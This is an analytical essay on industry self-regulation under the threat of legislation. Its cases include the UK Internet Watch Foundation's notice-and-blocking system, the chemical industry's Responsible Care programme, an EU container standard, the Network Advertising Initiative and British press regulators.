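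Nobody knew whether a court would convict a provider, and the police had never prosecuted one. Akdeniz (1997), in *The Regulation of Pornography and Child Pornography on the Internet*, called it debatable whether providers were publishers, distributors or mere carriers, like a telephone company. But the courts had begun to apply the old laws to computers. Earlier in 1996 a judge had ruled that image files counted as photographs and jailed a Birmingham University employee for three years for running an archive of them.

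On 2 August 1996 Mike Hoskins, who led the Metropolitan Police's Clubs and Vice Unit, told providers to clean up the internet or the police would intervene. Later that month Chief Inspector Stephen French sent them a letter listing 133 newsgroups to examine. *Police get tough on Internet's hard-core porn* (Bennetto, 1996) quoted French as saying that the alternative to cooperation was "enforcement". The letter also made it harder for a provider to claim that it had not known what it was carrying.

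The list went well beyond child abuse to include groups about wrestling, tickling and homosexuality. Akdeniz objected that the police were censoring legal discussion without any debate in Parliament. Pipex, one of the largest providers, dropped some of the groups, and its solicitor told Newsbytes, "This is a commercial decision because of the legal issues." Demon Internet refused to block the groups, according to The Independent's *The list and the hysteria*. The *Observer* newspaper then accused providers, and Demon in particular, of peddling child abuse, which put their reputations at risk too.

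Ian Taylor, the science and technology minister, also warned that unless providers regulated themselves, calls for legislation would grow and the police would "inevitably" act against them. His department brought the providers together with the police and the Home Office, the interior ministry. On 23 September, 52 days after Hoskins's meeting, two trade associations and a new foundation announced an agreement called R3 Safety-Net. Peter Dawe, a former chairman of Pipex, had started the foundation, which soon became the IWF, and his charitable trust offered it up to £500,000.

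According to the agreement's text, reproduced in *England's take on cyberporn*, if the industry settled on reasonable precautions, a provider that took them could have a defence against a charge of knowingly letting people distribute illegal material. In *Regulating*, the computer scientist Clayton (2002) described an unwritten understanding that the authorities would not prosecute providers who funded the IWF.

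The agreement also asked providers to make customers rate their own web pages for sex, nudity, violence and language. Most of those pages were legal, so nobody risked prosecution by leaving them unrated. By 2002, according to Clayton, only a handful of sites used the ratings, whereas the IWF had detected about 30,000 illegal Usenet posts, which providers removed. Rating was also a much bigger job, because everyone who published a page had to take part. Still, the industry promised both rating and removal on the same day, and only removal, which was backed by a threat of prosecution, had much effect.

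### From a report to a blocked page

The IWF opened its hotline in December 1996. Anyone can report a page anonymously. An analyst decides whether the images are likely to be illegal under British law and, if so, traces the server that stores them. If the server is in Britain, the IWF consults the police and sends the hosting company a notice to remove the material. If the server is abroad, the IWF alerts that country's hotline, or its police if there is no hotline.

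Foreign pages can stay online for much longer, so the IWF also puts their addresses on a list that internet providers use to block them. It updates the list twice a day and removes an address once the material is gone. The list is confidential because publishing it would give people a directory of child abuse images.

In 2012 the IWF processed 39,211 reports and judged that about a quarter showed potentially criminal material. Since 2014 its analysts have also searched for material proactively. In 2025 it assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed 311,610, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Types of Reports*. Much of the increase may come from this searching, so these figures do not show how fast the problem has grown.

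Internet companies pay for most of the IWF's work through membership fees, and the European Union has also contributed. At first the providers had considerable influence over the IWF's board. In 1998, after criticism of the IWF's performance, the government sent in advisers to suggest improvements (The Register, 2000). A review the next year reduced the providers' influence and gave the board an independent chair.

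Members promise to obey removal notices, but most notices are effective without that promise. The Internet Watch Foundation's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery* reports that 24 companies' services were used to host child abuse images in Britain in 2024, and that none of the companies was a member. Even so, 87 per cent of the notices led to removal within 24 hours.

The law better explains why even non-members remove the material that the IWF reports. A hosting company can usually avoid liability for illegal material it does not know about. Once it receives a notice, it must act quickly under Britain's E-Commerce Regulations, according to Devex's profile, *Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)*. The police know about the notice too, so a company that ignores it takes a serious risk. Non-members benefit from the hotline without funding it, but they must still remove what it finds.

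Deleting these images also costs a reputable hosting company almost nothing, and few of its customers would object. A film studio or a brewer, by contrast, loses sales when it follows a strict code. The IWF's success is therefore weak evidence that a similar body could make firms give up a profitable product.

### From 18 per cent to 0.3 per cent

When the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) began, British servers held more than 18 per cent of the world's known child sexual abuse images, according to the IWF's *Our history*. By 2017, the IWF put the share below 0.1 per cent. Its *Geographic Insights* reports that it traced 951 of 310,437 illegal web addresses, or about 0.3 per cent, to Britain in 2025. The IWF sent 164 notices about them, and hosts removed more than 88 per cent within 24 hours.

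The fall in the British share is impressive, but it reflects pages moving abroad as well as pages being removed. Suppose the IWF knows of 100 illegal pages, 18 of them hosted in Britain. If British companies delete all 18 and the owners put them back online abroad, the British share falls to zero but there are still 100 pages. The share would also fall if British hosts removed nothing while the number of foreign pages grew.

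IWF analysts describe websites moving from host to host, and sometimes from country to country, to keep material available. The Netherlands' share of illegal addresses fell from 29 to 11 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while Bulgaria's rose from 9 to 28 per cent. The IWF attributes the Dutch fall largely to good monitoring and fast removal, and the Bulgarian rise to a few sites. The IWF does not establish that the same sites moved from one country to the other.

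The British figure is also volatile because it is so small. It more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 287 addresses to 987, mostly because of one website. The comparison with 1996 is even rougher, because the early reports were mainly about Usenet posts and today's are almost all about web pages. The record supports the claim that Britain has become a poor place to store these images, but it cannot show that fewer are available worldwide.

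### The demand that every provider block

Removal notices worked less well once offenders moved from Usenet to websites, most of which were hosted outside Britain. The threat of prosecution was also less useful, because a provider that only connects a customer to a foreign page is much less exposed to the law than a company that stores the page. The government therefore threatened legislation instead.

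The Home Office began pressing providers to block foreign pages in 2001, according to *Internet Censorship in the United Kingdom* (McIntyre, 2018). BT, the largest provider, introduced a blocking system in 2004 that used the IWF's list. In 2006 the Home Office demanded that every company selling broadband to the public do the same by the end of 2007, and threatened a law if they did not. The IWF never made blocking a condition of membership.

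All the major providers complied, though some small ones refused. In 2009 a survey by the regulator Ofcom found that blocking covered more than 98 per cent of home connections, and the Home Office shelved its plans for a law. The market was concentrated, so ministers could reach nearly every home by persuading a few firms. As late as 2015, four companies had 92 per cent of fixed broadband customers.

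Blocking achieves less than those figures suggest. Macdonald thought in *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation* that a determined person with moderate technical knowledge could easily get around it. Blocking is mainly useful for stopping people from coming across the images by accident.

### Who decides what is illegal?

Critics of the IWF mainly object that a private body, without a court order, decides what people in Britain may see. The IWF usually replies that it only applies laws made by Parliament, but it has had to choose how broadly to act on them, sometimes under government pressure. In 2000 its chief executive, David Kerr, argued that shutting down newsgroups would do little for children whose pictures were already online. In 2003, after pressure from the Home Office, the IWF required members to drop whole newsgroups that regularly contained illegal images or had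 names that seemed to condone abuse. Critics pointed out that most posts in some of these groups were legal.

The best-known test came on 5 December 2008, when the IWF added to its blocking list the Wikipedia article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions whose cover showed a naked girl of about ten. Providers blocked the article's text, but the image file remained accessible at another address. Some providers' filters also sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared addresses, which stopped many people in Britain from editing the site.

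After Wikipedia complained, the IWF reviewed its decision and still considered the image potentially illegal. But on 9 December its board took the page off the list, citing the image's age and wide availability. No court ever ruled on the image. In removing the page from the list anyway, the IWF used more discretion than simply applying the law requires.

The IWF reversed the Wikipedia block within four days, probably faster than a court would have. But Wikipedia's huge audience noticed the problem at once. The owner of an obscure site might never find out, because the IWF almost never tells sites that it has listed them, and many providers have shown a false error message for blocked pages. Some providers also used crude methods that blocked unrelated pages.

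The IWF's board asked Ken Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, to examine its work against human-rights law. His audit, published in January 2014, found its policies broadly compatible with that law. He defended the lack of prior court approval because it let the IWF act fast. In 2012, 56 per cent of the British material it found was removed or blocked within an hour. He also thought courts would probably treat the IWF's decisions as public acts and could overturn them, a conclusion the board welcomed, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Human Rights Audit*.

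Macdonald still recommended putting a human-rights expert on the board, holding independent inspections at least every two years, and having a retired judge decide final appeals. The IWF adopted a new appeals process, open to anyone who believes it has wrongly assessed a page. The IWF reviews the decision first, then the police do, and finally a retired High Court judge can rule on it. In 2015 the inspection team also gained a human-rights adviser, according to the University of Bristol's *Andrew Charlesworth appointed to Internet Watch Foundation hotline audit team*.

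When McIntyre wrote in 2018, nobody had used the new process. That may be because the IWF makes few mistakes, or because the owners of blocked pages don't know about the block. In *Informal Censorship*, Open Rights Group asks for compulsory notices on blocked pages and published information about appeals. The IWF could grant both requests without revealing the list.

Macdonald also advised the IWF to stop handling adult pornography. He argued that child abuse images are usually easy to identify, but that deciding whether adult material is illegal can take complex legal reasoning, so a private body is more likely to get it wrong. The IWF had stopped this work by mid-2017.

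### The Online Safety Act and AI-generated images

The Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom power over the companies that the IWF had mostly dealt with by notice and persuasion. Search engines and sites that carry users' posts, such as social networks, must now assess the risk of illegal material on their services and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In late 2026 the IWF reported that strengthened protections from Ofcom would require more sites to guard against child abuse images.

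Companies can use the IWF's services to meet their new duties under the Act, but the Act did not make the IWF a regulator or require companies to join it. Besides its list of addresses, the IWF supplies more than three million "hashes", digital fingerprints that let a site recognise a known image when someone tries to upload it. The arrangement has moved closer to co-regulation, with Ofcom enforcing the duties and the IWF supplying some of the tools. Home broadband providers' use of the blocking list remains voluntary.

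AI-generated images are a growing but still small part of the IWF's work. It found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before, according to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. That year it also acted on more than 310,000 web addresses, each of which may lead to many images. Of the AI-generated videos, 65 per cent were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other videos. In October 2026 the IWF said it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

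Realistic AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal in Britain. In 1994 Parliament had extended the Protection of Children Act to "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs, because it feared that offenders would claim their pictures showed no real child. A British host that receives a notice about a realistic AI-generated image therefore faces much the same legal risk as it would with a photograph.

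## What do studies across industries find about self-regulation and legal threat?

Studies across industries suggest that a legal threat can get firms to promise restraint, but that whether they keep the promise depends more on inspection and the cost of complying. In a single case such as the Internet Watch Foundation, the threat, the bad publicity and the low cost of complying were all present at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing firms or agreements can separate some of these effects, though few of the studies measure the threat itself.

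### Two European agreements

Héritier and Eckert studied the European PVC and paper agreements to test two expectations. They expected firms to regulate themselves once officials took the first steps towards a law, and they expected agreements to perform better the more closely officials controlled them.

The first expectation held in both industries. The second is harder to judge because official control was weak in both, so the comparison includes no closely supervised agreement. Market incentives contributed to the paper agreement's better results. Paper mills buy waste paper as a raw material, while PVC makers had less to gain from old pipes and window frames.

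But if the market was pushing paper mills towards recycling, they might have recycled nearly as much without an agreement. To measure a code's effect, researchers need to compare signatories with similar firms that did not sign, and the chemical industry has many such firms.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical producers introduced a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, followed in 1988–89. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000.

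Writers disagree about how far the fear of new laws explains Responsible Care. Nick Basta, writing in the trade press, mentions the view that companies were trying "to head off an avalanche of regulation". Vidovic and Khanna (2011) instead treat the programme as an attempt to repair the industry's image, and contrast it with programmes in Europe and Japan that regulators backed with a threat of stricter rules. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, finds both motives.

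The chemical industry did have an image to repair. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. The public did not distinguish one company from another, except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant. Public distrust also encourages legislators to act, so it is hard to separate the industry's wish to repair its image from its wish to avoid legislation. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government already distrusted.

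Responsible Care began in the United States too late to prevent Congress's first legislative response to Bhopal, a 1986 law that required plants to report their toxic chemical emissions to the federal government. The government published these data, which researchers could then use to test the programme.

The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies. They had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering subjects such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. The codes set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could therefore have complied by using less office paper.

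Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a company for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

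### Slower progress on pollution

Some scholars thought such a programme could work without penalties because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers at meetings, managers would absorb new values, and companies would learn useful techniques from one another. Others expected companies to join for the sake of their reputations and then do little. King and Lenox tested these predictions against each other.

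The study covered about 1,500 companies, using the emissions their plants reported between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry as a whole was getting cleaner over this period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

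King and Lenox suggest that membership may have served as a smoke screen. Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Once they all follow the same code on paper, a careless company looks much like a careful one. The careless company can also cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it took reasonable care.

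Their comparison has a weakness, because companies chose whether to join. A company might join because it expects trouble cutting its emissions, in which case membership would not have caused its slow progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that were unrelated to the plant they were examining. They used records for 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001.

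Suppose a company owns one plant in Ohio and several in Texas, and it joins Responsible Care because of conditions at the Texas plants. The Ohio plant is then in the programme for reasons that did not originate there. If many such plants pollute more than similar plants whose owners did not join, the programme itself is more likely to be the cause.

Using this method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year. A plant whose pollution began at 100 and followed this trend would reach about 66 after ten years, and one polluting 15.9 per cent more would reach about 77. Members could therefore truthfully report that their pollution was falling steadily, even though they would have polluted less outside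 the programme.

The estimate depends on the assumption that conditions in Texas affect pollution in Ohio only through the programme. That could be wrong, because a company under pressure in Texas might move its dirtiest production to Ohio, and the estimate would then count the extra pollution as an effect of Responsible Care. In an earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found only that members did not cut their pollution relative to comparable non-members. The evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

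### Fewer accidents in the same years

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also studied accidents, where the programme did much better. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they put the American chemical industry's annual losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion. They counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that membership cut the likelihood of one by about 69 per cent over the same years, 1988 to 2001. That is roughly three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. Accidents this serious are rare, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

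The programme failed on pollution but succeeded on accidents, with the same members and no outside inspectors, probably because companies bear more of the harm from accidents. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, stops production and injures its staff, so managers have a strong reason to adopt better ways of handling dangerous reactions. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant, and cutting them often costs the company money. King and Lenox had allowed that a code without penalties might spread good practice where the practice was also profitable, and the accident results fit that exception. Compliance with the nuclear operators' institute similarly paid for itself because plants ran more reliably.

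Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. Companies estimate and report their own emissions, so a member that began to measure more carefully might report more pollution without emitting more. Deaths and hospital admissions are much harder to miss. Nobody has shown that better measurement accounts for the pollution results, but it would make the programme look less effective than it was.

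Findings also vary with the kind of programme that researchers include. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a literature in which some economists find voluntary programmes quite effective and others find them useless or harmful. Several of the studies on both sides concern the 33/50 programme, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their emissions of 17 chemicals. Economists reached opposite conclusions about it, so their disagreement comes partly from their statistical methods. Because the EPA ran the programme, neither conclusion is much evidence about an industry that polices itself.

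In 2002, after Lenox had publicised the results, the association's Terry Yosie replied that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a modern management system, and that a new security programme required outside verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor. According to a federal report that King cites in an article for Tuck School of Business, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. The results for 1988 to 2001 describe an honour system that the industry has since abandoned, so it would be unfair to apply them to the present system.

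Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already identified the weaknesses of letting companies judge themselves. He thought chemical companies would be better regulated by industry, government and the public together. Certification meets only part of that proposal, because the member company chooses and pays the auditor.

None of these studies directly tests the effect of a legal threat. Members and non-members were subject to the same Congress, so both faced any threat of new chemical laws. If that threat made every company cleaner, a comparison between the two groups would not show it. The studies measure only what membership adds to the effect of any such threat, and for pollution before 2002 they found no environmental benefit.

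### Who keeps a promise to the regulator?

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel came closer to measuring legal pressure in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The EPA offers lower penalties to companies that look for, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel treated such a report as a public commitment to self-regulation and asked which plants then followed through and complied better with the law.

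Plants were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Frequent inspections carry an implied threat, because a violation can lead to a fine. But they would happen whether or not the company had promised to regulate itself, while a regulator who makes an explicit threat is demanding that promise. A company that gives in may only want the regulator to go away, which the promise achieves as soon as it is made. Short and Toffel think explicit threats can also weaken a company's sense that it ought to comply.

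The EPA probably threatened plants it already suspected, and those plants may have been worse at keeping promises for reasons unrelated to the threats. Short and Toffel could control for a plant's recorded history, but not for everything an official knew about it. Inspectors do not choose plants at random either.

If the findings are right, they support half of the claim that self-regulation needs the state. Continuing public pressure seems to help get firms to follow a code, as the claim predicts. But an open threat, which is supposed to get the code written, may bring in firms that have little intention of following it, and legislators who measure success by the number of signatories would miss this.

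The study covers individual plants that made promises to a government agency under an existing law. Members of an industry body also watch one another and share a reputation, so they might respond differently. The finding about plants that complied poorly probably still applies to industry bodies, because a company that cannot obey the law is unlikely to follow a stricter voluntary code.

### How a threat broke up the container standard

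*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes a case in which a threat seems to have ended self-regulation. To find out why European transport companies failed to agree on a standard freight container, Meyer interviewed 18 people involved in the negotiations or the industry.

The ordinary international shipping container is a poor fit for the wooden pallets that European factories use. Road, rail and water carriers had therefore developed their own containers, which often could not move between types of transport without reloading. In the mid-1990s companies that combined road and rail began working on a common design in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement on a long and a short container. The new design would hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in a similar international container.

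The European Commission tried to hurry them along in 2003 by proposing to recognise the design as an official European standard. The standard would have remained voluntary, but the Commission hinted that it might later reward companies that used it or penalise those that did not, and refused to say how. Rumours spread that companies would have to withdraw their existing containers within a few years, and the industry took the threat seriously.

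Carriers that had ignored the committee now had a reason to oppose it. Road hauliers and shipping companies joined the negotiations, and the consensus disappeared. Barge operators could not afford to take part in technical meetings, but they lobbied politicians, arguing that their boats would hold only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four, which would cut their capacity by a quarter. CEN never held a vote.

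The Commission's proposal also needed the approval of national governments and the European Parliament, so opponents had two more chances to stop it. The governments dropped it after one round of discussion. Parliament voted to make the container narrower to fit the frames of seagoing ships, but the narrower container would no longer have suited the pallets. The Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008.

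Meyer concludes that the committee could agree because it was small and its members wanted similar things. The threat of legislation raised the stakes and brought in everyone else. He also disputes the assumption that firms always want to avoid legislation. Some of the road-and-rail companies may have welcomed a law that forced their competitors to adopt their preferred container.

The case is a real exception to Héritier and Eckert's expectations, since the threat was credible and officials had considerable control over the process. But the threat was unusual. In most of the economic models, officials threaten the whole industry with a law it dislikes, and the industry can avoid the law by adopting a code. Here the Commission threatened to impose the code itself, so firms that disliked the code could gain nothing by supporting it. Such a threat is likely to divide an industry whose members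 have different needs.

The committee's success before 2003 was also more limited than it may appear. Its agreement was still preliminary after six years, and the barge operators' objections would have been just as valid if the Commission had made no threat. Without the threat, the road-and-rail companies might have adopted a standard that few others used.

### The codes that history leaves out

Evidence about whole industries is skewed because historians write about self-regulatory bodies that lasted or made headlines, and studying a single case more carefully can't correct this. For example, the comics publishers' weak code of 1948 would be almost unknown if the much stricter one of 1954 had not followed it.

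Crediting a code whenever a threatened bill fails is a similar mistake, because most bills in Congress fail, including many that no industry has tried to head off. Suppose legislators threaten 100 industries with bills, 20 of which would pass if the industries did nothing. Half the industries, picked at random, adopt codes that have no influence on legislators. About 10 of those 50 get a law anyway, and the other 40 can say that their code prevented one. A historian who looked only at industries with codes would report an 80 per cent success rate, even though the industries without codes escaped legislation just as often.

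The record can also understate the effect of codes. If industries adopt codes mainly when a law is close, more of them will face a law afterwards, and codes that delayed or softened legislation will look like failures. For instance, cigarette makers adopted a code in 1964 and a federal law followed, but it was milder than the rule the companies had feared. It is impossible to tell which error is present without knowing how likely each bill was to pass in the first place.

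A better study would start from a list of threats instead of a list of self-regulatory bodies. Researchers would record every serious bill or proposed rule aimed at an industry's conduct over several decades, including those the industry ignored. They would then note whether the industry wrote a code, whether a law passed and, most importantly, whether firms changed what they did. Outsiders would have to measure changes in firms' conduct, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it sent teenagers to buy video games.

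The study would also need threats that grew or faded for reasons unrelated to the industry's behaviour. For example, a committee chairman championing a bill might die or lose his seat over some other issue. If firms in that industry then relaxed their standards while similar firms in other industries did not, the threat had probably been restraining them. If a new chairman took up a neglected subject and the industry soon adopted a code, the threat probably prompted the code. The comparison would have to include firms that had not adopted the code, because a threat can change their conduct too.

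Researchers have used part of this design to study Responsible Care. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at member plants before and after the 2005 certification rule with accidents at similar plants outside the programme. It covers 1,460 plants owned by 956 firms between 1995 and 2010. This comparison can isolate the effect of certification if nothing else changed for members alone at about the same time. A similar study of legal threats would have far fewer cases, because it would have to compare industries rather than chemical plants.

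## What happens when the threat fades or was never there?

The self-regulatory body for American online advertisers lost most of its members after a privacy law became less likely in 2001, and grew again once a law became more likely. British newspapers have repeatedly reformed their regulator after political warnings, but by 2024 no version of it had ever fined a newspaper. Private systems in electrical safety, diamond dealing and kosher food have lasted for decades with little legislative threat, because people with something to lose had their own reasons to check compliance.

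### How online advertisers left and came back

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) represents companies that place advertisements on other firms' websites. These companies use cookies, small files stored in people's browsers, to track them across sites and choose advertisements based on their browsing. Several of the largest companies announced the NAI in November 1999 at a government workshop on the practice.

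The rules that members published in July 2000 required them to make websites disclose the tracking and let people opt out of it. Members also promised not to build profiles from identifiable medical or financial data. The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) called this a "solid self-regulatory scheme" and put the members' share of the industry above 90 per cent. Most of the commissioners still asked Congress for a law, because only a law could bind the remaining companies, new entrants and any member that dropped out. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, fearing that the request would discourage industries from regulating themselves.

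In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, promised more privacy enforcement but said it was "too soon" to conclude that Congress could write a workable law, citing recent experience with privacy notices from financial firms. Nothing the advertisers had done seems to have changed his mind, so the case is close to a test of what happens when a threat fades for reasons unrelated to the industry's conduct.

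In *The Network Advertising Initiative*, a study for the World Privacy Forum, Dixon (2007) used archived web pages to reconstruct the NAI's membership. The table shows this membership alongside the prospect of a federal law. From 2002, the NAI also admitted associate members, who did not have to follow its rules.

| Date | Prospect of a federal privacy law | Full members | Associates |
|---|---|---|---|
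| November 2000 | FTC has asked Congress for one | 12 | 0 |
| November 2001 | FTC chairman calls it too soon | 5 | 0 |
| November 2002 | Remote | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | Remote | 2 | 2 |
| November 2005 | Remote | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | FTC hearings revive the subject | 8 | 17 |
| August 2007 | FTC plans a public meeting on it | 10 | 0 |

The dot-com crash contributed along with the fading threat. The FTC's *Self-Regulatory Principles For Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009) notes that many of these companies had gone out of business by the early 2000s. But two survivors, L90 and 24/7 Media, switched from full to associate membership between 2001 and 2002, which let them keep their connection with the NAI without its obligations.

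The crash also cannot explain why so few companies joined during the recovery. Online advertising sales rose from $6 billion in 2002 to more than $16.6 billion in 2006, when the NAI still had only eight full members. A consultant told an industry conference in July 2007 that at least 50 companies claimed to target advertisements by behaviour, so about four in five were free-riders.

Inspection faded too. The NAI had hired TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, to handle complaints. In 2002 TRUSTe published how many complaints it received and what most of them were about. From 2003 it counted only the complaints it had resolved, from 2005 it no longer broke them down by subject, and after August 2006 it published nothing about the NAI. In 2005 TRUSTe was also an associate member of the NAI, which it was supposed to police.

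Meanwhile, the rules stayed as they were in 2000. People opted out by accepting a special cookie, so they lost the opt-out if they deleted their cookies, as people worried about tracking often do. The rules also did not cover newer tracking files stored elsewhere on the computer. Most of the economic models assume that self-regulation does not decay in this way.

### What the returning threat achieved

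Critics attacked the NAI's record at the FTC's public meeting in November 2007, and a month later the FTC proposed its own principles for the industry. In April 2008 the NAI published a draft of new rules that would have banned using data about children under 13 to target advertisements. The final version, in December, allowed it with a parent's consent. Leibowitz (2009), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, observed that the NAI had not found enough industry support for the ban. He warned that this might be the "last clear chance" for self-regulation.

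NAI membership then grew quickly. IAPP (2012) reported more than 80 members in February 2012, a month before the FTC asked Congress to consider a general privacy law, and the NAI reported almost 100 in its review for 2013. The industry was also growing, so the threat may not explain all of the increase. Members had to declare publicly that they followed the code, and the FTC could prosecute a false declaration as deception. This helped hold members to the code, but it gave companies no reason to join, since they could avoid the risk of prosecution by staying out.

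The NAI said it found no material violations in 2014, only minor problems such as broken opt-out links. Its own staff did the checking, so this is weaker evidence than the FTC's test purchases of video games.

Congress never passed the law, but the states began to pass their own. The NAI stopped enforcing its code in July 2023. Its *Network Advertising Initiative Principles & Self-Regulatory Framework* (2024) replaced the code with five broad principles that mostly refer members back to the law. Staff now check that a company has a privacy notice and written procedures, and they interview the company once a year, but their advice on best practice is not binding.

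The NAI's president, Leigh Freund, explained, "We didn't want to be a 51st state law." According to MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead*, members now have to offer an opt-out only where a law requires one, and the laws of Tennessee, Iowa and Indiana do not appear to require one for much of this advertising. People in those states therefore lost a protection the old code gave them. Loeb & Loeb's *The NAI Sunsets Its Legacy Opt-Out Tools* (2025) reports that the NAI also shut down its own opt-out tools in September 2025, though it still directs people to another trade group's tools.

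The NAI is still doing well, although the threat that led to its creation and the rules it was created to enforce are both gone. NAI (2026) reports that it has 74 members and kept 92 per cent of its existing members over its latest review cycle, and it attributes most of the losses to mergers. Companies now pay it to help them understand a patchwork of laws.

### Newspapers in the last chance saloon

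British newspapers have received more warnings than any other industry in this comparison. A royal commission recommended a press council in 1949, and publishers did nothing until a member of Parliament introduced a bill to impose one. The table lists the main warnings since then.

| Warning | What the newspapers changed |
|---|---|
| 1952: a bill for a statutory council | Set up a voluntary council the next year |
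| 1962: a second royal commission criticises the council | Added members from outside the press |
| 1990: a committee under the lawyer David Calcutt gives self-regulation one more trial | Replaced the Press Council with the Press Complaints Commission |
| 1993: Calcutt recommends a statutory tribunal | Gave outsiders a majority on the commission and appointed a privacy commissioner |
| 1997: Diana, Princess of Wales, dies in a car pursued by photographers | Tightened the rules on harassment and on children |
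| 2012: the Leveson inquiry reports | Replaced the commission with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) |

In 1989 David Mellor, a Home Office minister, said the press was drinking in the "last chance saloon". Calcutt's 1990 report proposed giving the new commission 18 months to prove itself, with a statutory tribunal to follow if it failed. His second report, in 1993, concluded that it had failed. The government considered the tribunal for two years and then rejected it. After that, editors had good reason to doubt that any deadline was final.

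The Press Council could only ask newspapers to print its criticism of them. Newspapers agreed to print the Press Complaints Commission's rulings against them, but the Commission could not fine them, order compensation or make them produce evidence. In 2011 the owner of the *Daily Express* withdrew its titles from the Commission.

The lack of investigative power mattered most when reporters at the *News of the World* were intercepting people's voicemail. The commission looked into this and reported in 2009 that it had seen no evidence the paper had materially misled it. Less than two years later, the public learned that the paper had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The paper closed, the commission withdrew its report, and the prime minister appointed Lord Justice Leveson to investigate the press.

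Leveson proposed that the newspaper industry run its own regulator and that an independent body certify whether it met set standards. Parliament added a financial penalty for newspapers that didn't join, in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Suppose someone sues a newspaper, each side spends £200,000 and the newspaper wins. The loser normally pays most of the winner's costs. Under section 40, a newspaper that hadn't joined a certified regulator would normally have had to pay both sides' costs, £400,000, despite winning. A member would have had some protection from costs even when it lost.

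Section 40 needed a minister to bring it into force, and none ever did. Most large publishers joined IPSO, which did not apply for certification. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* handled complaints themselves. A small rival regulator, Impress, won certification in 2016, but no major national newspaper joined it. Publishers argued that section 40 would punish them for printing true stories, and in 2018 the government promised to repeal it. That year several large publishers agreed to compulsory low-cost arbitration through IPSO, while MPs were voting on whether to revive parts of Leveson's programme. Parliament repealed section 40 in the Media Act 2024.

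IPSO is stronger than its predecessors on paper. It can decide where a newspaper prints a correction, and it can fine a publisher up to £1 million for serious and systematic failures. It had not fined any publisher by the time section 40 was repealed. Perhaps no failure was bad enough, but IPSO is also funded by the publishers it would have to fine.

It is hard to tell whether newspapers behave worse when ministers lose interest, because the courts became much stricter over the same period. Judges used the Human Rights Act 1998 to develop a right to sue for misuse of private information. A former editor of the *News of the World* went to prison over phone hacking, and its owner has paid victims hundreds of millions of pounds. Those penalties probably explain more of any improvement than the work of a regulator that had never fined anyone.

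### Electrical goods, diamonds and kosher food

Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, grew out of insurers' fear of fires. William Merrill, an engineer, inspected electrical equipment for insurers at the Chicago world's fair of 1893 and opened a laboratory with their support the next year. Manufacturers pay the organisation to test their products and may put its label on those that pass. Inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check that the goods on sale match the tested sample.

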